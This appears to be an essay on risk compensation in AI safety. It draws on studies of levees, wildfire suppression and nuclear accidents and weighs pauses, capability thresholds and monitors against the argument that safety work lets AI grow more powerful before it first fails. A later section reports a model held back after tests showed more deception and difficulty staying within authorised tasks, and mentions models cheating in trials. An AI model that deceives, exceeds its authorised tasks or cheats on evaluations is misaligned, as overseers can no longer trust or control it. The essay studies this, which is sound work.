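Societies have longer experience with flood protection than with AI safety. In 1964 builders put up new levees around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and killed about 6,000 people.

*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared four areas along the Jamuna River. Since the 1960s a levee has protected one bank but not the other. Population grew faster in the better protected areas. A record flood in 2017 killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected countryside and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected countryside, although it covered similar shares of the land. In the two towns, it killed 2 per 100,000 behind the stronger levees and 1 per 100,000 behind the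 weaker ones.

These rates are weak evidence for any conclusion because, given the areas' populations, they amount to about nine deaths altogether. Ferdous and colleagues also urge caution, because the areas differ in other ways, such as literacy. They add that the protected areas suffer less damage from ordinary floods and have had more economic growth.

There is better evidence that levees attract building. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, used records of thousands of American levees and about 70 years of land use. After a levee went up, towns expanded faster on the land behind it than in the surrounding county. Rules can encourage this. In *Unnatural Disaster*, an article about flooding on the Mississippi, the chairman of a US Army Corps of Engineers committee explains that controls on building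 behind a levee end once it meets the standards of the federal flood insurance programme. This is close to Wei Dai's worry, because a visible safeguard removes the official reason for restraint while some of the danger remains. But Ding and colleagues also found signs that later laws had gradually reversed levees' effect on building.

Total harm need not rise even when more people live in danger. *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* (Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020. Deaths fell almost fivefold between the 1950s and the 2010s. Economic losses nearly doubled, from €37 billion to €71 billion a decade, but fell by about two thirds as a share of GDP. Better flood defences reduced harm by 14% to 21%, depending on the type of harm. Their full effect was probably larger, because the study left out floods that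 they prevented completely. Lower vulnerability, due to measures such as early warnings, evacuation and sturdier buildings, reduced harm by 39% to 63%.

Levees have the effect that Comparison describes, since they let more people and property build up before a flood overtops them. In Europe, other measures more than offset this effect on deaths. Most of those measures worked more by limiting the harm from floods than by preventing them.

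### Putting out the small fires

In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024), simulated fires differed only in how hard people tried to put them out. With maximum effort, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody intervened. More than twice as much of each fire burned at high severity. The average rise in severity was as large as that from 102 years of simulated climate drying.

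Kreider and colleagues nevertheless found that total burned area was smaller with suppression. It started much lower but grew faster as conditions became drier, doubling every 14 years instead of every 39.

Two processes can make the remaining fires worse. The first is selection. Firefighters can put out mild fires but not extreme ones, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme. Suppose 99 fires would burn one hectare each and another would burn 100. If firefighters stop the 99, the average fire size rises from about 2 hectares to 100, but the total area burned falls from 199 hectares to 100 and the largest fire is no bigger than before. The second process is the build-up of dead wood that small fires would have cleared, which makes later fires worse. Kreider and colleagues deliberately left this build-up out of the simulation, so their figures reflect only selection and may understate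 the full effect.

If safety measures stop weak AI systems from failing but not strong ones, the first failure will come from a strong system, and Comparison will be true. But if the strong system would have failed just as badly anyway, preventing the earlier failures has only reduced the total harm. The anti-safety argument therefore needs something harmful to build up because early failures were prevented, such as power that systems would not have gained if a weaker one had failed.

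Suppression can also work well on large fires. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that in a simulated Mediterranean landscape, strong, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89%, and large fires burned less too. Kreider and colleagues recommend letting mild fires burn where it is safe and concentrating on more intense ones. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to focus less on small faults and more on failures that people could not survive.

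### Fewer reactor accidents and larger losses

The record of nuclear accidents is the best support for the anti-safety argument. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents at nuclear power facilities and other parts of the fuel cycle between 1946 and 2014, with a dollar value for each. Accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer per operating reactor, and the rate dropped markedly after Chernobyl. By 2015 there were two or three a year for every 1,000 reactors.

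Around the time of Three Mile Island, the median loss among nuclear accidents above $20 million fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became much more likely relative to typical ones. In the later period, accidents above a given loss were only about three and a half times as common as accidents above ten times that loss. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 alone caused nearly 60% of all the damage in the database, so most of the recorded damage happened after 1980, even though accidents per reactor had become less frequent.

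Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety improvements after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents while leaving, or even increasing, the extreme ones. They compare this with other complex systems in which better control prevents small failures but leads to larger ones. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Many more reactors were running after 1980, operators may have reported more of the small accidents, and a single earthquake and tsunami, at Fukushima, account for much of the total losses. With losses this uneven, a few decades without an accident like Fukushima would have given the opposite impression.

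The expected loss also depends on the assumed maximum severity of an accident. If no accident can be worse than Fukushima, Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year. If an accident could be ten times as bad, the estimate rises to about $5.5 billion a year, and with no limit on severity it is infinite.

| Danger | What became rarer or smaller | What became larger | Total harm |
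|---|---|---|---|
| Floods in Europe, 1950–2020 | Deaths, and losses as a share of GDP | Population and property at risk | Deaths fell almost fivefold, while losses in euros nearly doubled |
| Simulated wildfires | Small and mild fires | The share of burning that was severe | Burned area fell |
| Nuclear accidents, 1946–2014 | Accidents per reactor, and the median loss | The most extreme losses | Most of the recorded damage came after 1980, mainly from one accident |

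In each case, protection was accompanied by either a larger share of harm coming from the worst events or more people and property exposed to them. Total harm fell in the fire simulation, but whether it fell for European floods depends on whether one counts deaths or euros. Nuclear losses may have risen, but that conclusion depends on a single accident. None of these dangers grows in power as AI does. An AI company that avoids an accident can use the income to build a stronger model, whereas a levee doesn't make the river stronger. This makes AI a more natural case for Comparison than any of the three, but it also means that their totals can't settle whether AI safety does net harm.

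### Measures that hold power down

The strongest objection to Comparison is that some safety measures limit power instead of helping it grow. If a permanent ban on AI above a certain level of power held, any system that would otherwise have passed that level would be less powerful when it first failed.

Whether Comparison is true of a temporary pause depends on how the pause is used. Suppose a system's safeguards will stop working at power 50, and developers pause for two years when it reaches 30. If nothing else changes, people gain two years before the failure, which still happens at power 50. Comparison is then false, because the system is no more powerful when it fails. If researchers use the pause to build safeguards that hold until power 80, Comparison is true. The anti-safety argument therefore applies to a pause that is used well, unless the better safeguards also make it possible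 that the system never fails.

Pauses are also hard to keep up. Gan reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that competitors have a harder time holding a steady pace when they can hide what their systems can do.

AI companies have adopted conditional pauses, known as capability thresholds. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety procedures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "high" capability in a dangerous area, and while it develops a model with "critical" capability. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

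These thresholds hold back more powerful systems only until the safeguards are ready. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold concerning chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. Research that speeds up the development of such protections also lets a company pass its thresholds sooner. That research therefore works in favour of Comparison, although the thresholds themselves work against it.

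Companies may also build right up to a safety threshold. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that 24% of the country's developed land lies within 250 metres of the edge of the official 100-year floodplain, where the flood risk doesn't suddenly stop. An AI company might likewise build many systems just below a threshold, believing that anything below it is safe. Even so, those systems would be less powerful than if there were no threshold.

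### The model that OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

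Critics of Comparison can point out that a safety test kept a finished model off the market, at a real cost to the company. A model that nobody outside the company can use has less access and authority, so the test reduced AI's power for at least a few weeks. If delaying releases also slows progress, AI's power will grow less quickly.

A failed test stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from causing an accident in public use, but the company soon released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model has a hidden fault, the first serious failure may now come from it instead of its predecessor.

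The episode does not show that the test did harm. In Gray Swan's trials, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any of the 19 other models, so OpenAI may have corrected the fault rather than postponed its effects, though there is no matching figure for GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay of a few weeks is also too short to make a failure much more severe. The case gives modest support to Comparison and little to the conclusion that safety measures make things worse.

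Now that OpenAI has held back, a discovery that helps a model pass the company's tests can bring a release forward. This also weakens one defence of safety work, that safer technology can't lead developers to take more risk if they aren't holding back.

### Which measures the argument touches

| Measure | Effect on power at first failure | Does the argument touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Raises it, by making the model last longer and sell better | Yes |
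| Fixing obvious faults so that a release can go ahead | Raises it if hidden faults remain | Yes |
| Monitors and emergency stops | Raise it by preventing early failures, but may also limit the damage of later ones | In part |
| Tests and incident reports | Depends on whether people stop when the results are bad | Only if they carry on regardless |
| Thresholds that require safeguards | Hold it down until the safeguards are ready | Only after a company passes them |
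| A temporary pause | Little or none, unless researchers use the time to strengthen safeguards | Hardly, if it only adds time |
| Lasting limits on access and authority | Lower it | No |
| A lasting cap on capability | Lowers it | No |

The same research can have different effects depending on the rules around it. If a company can build whatever it likes, it may respond to a better monitor by giving a system control of more computers. If a law limits what the system may control, the same monitor can only make it safer. *Notes on risk compensation* therefore suggests that people who work on safety might also push for a cap on capability.
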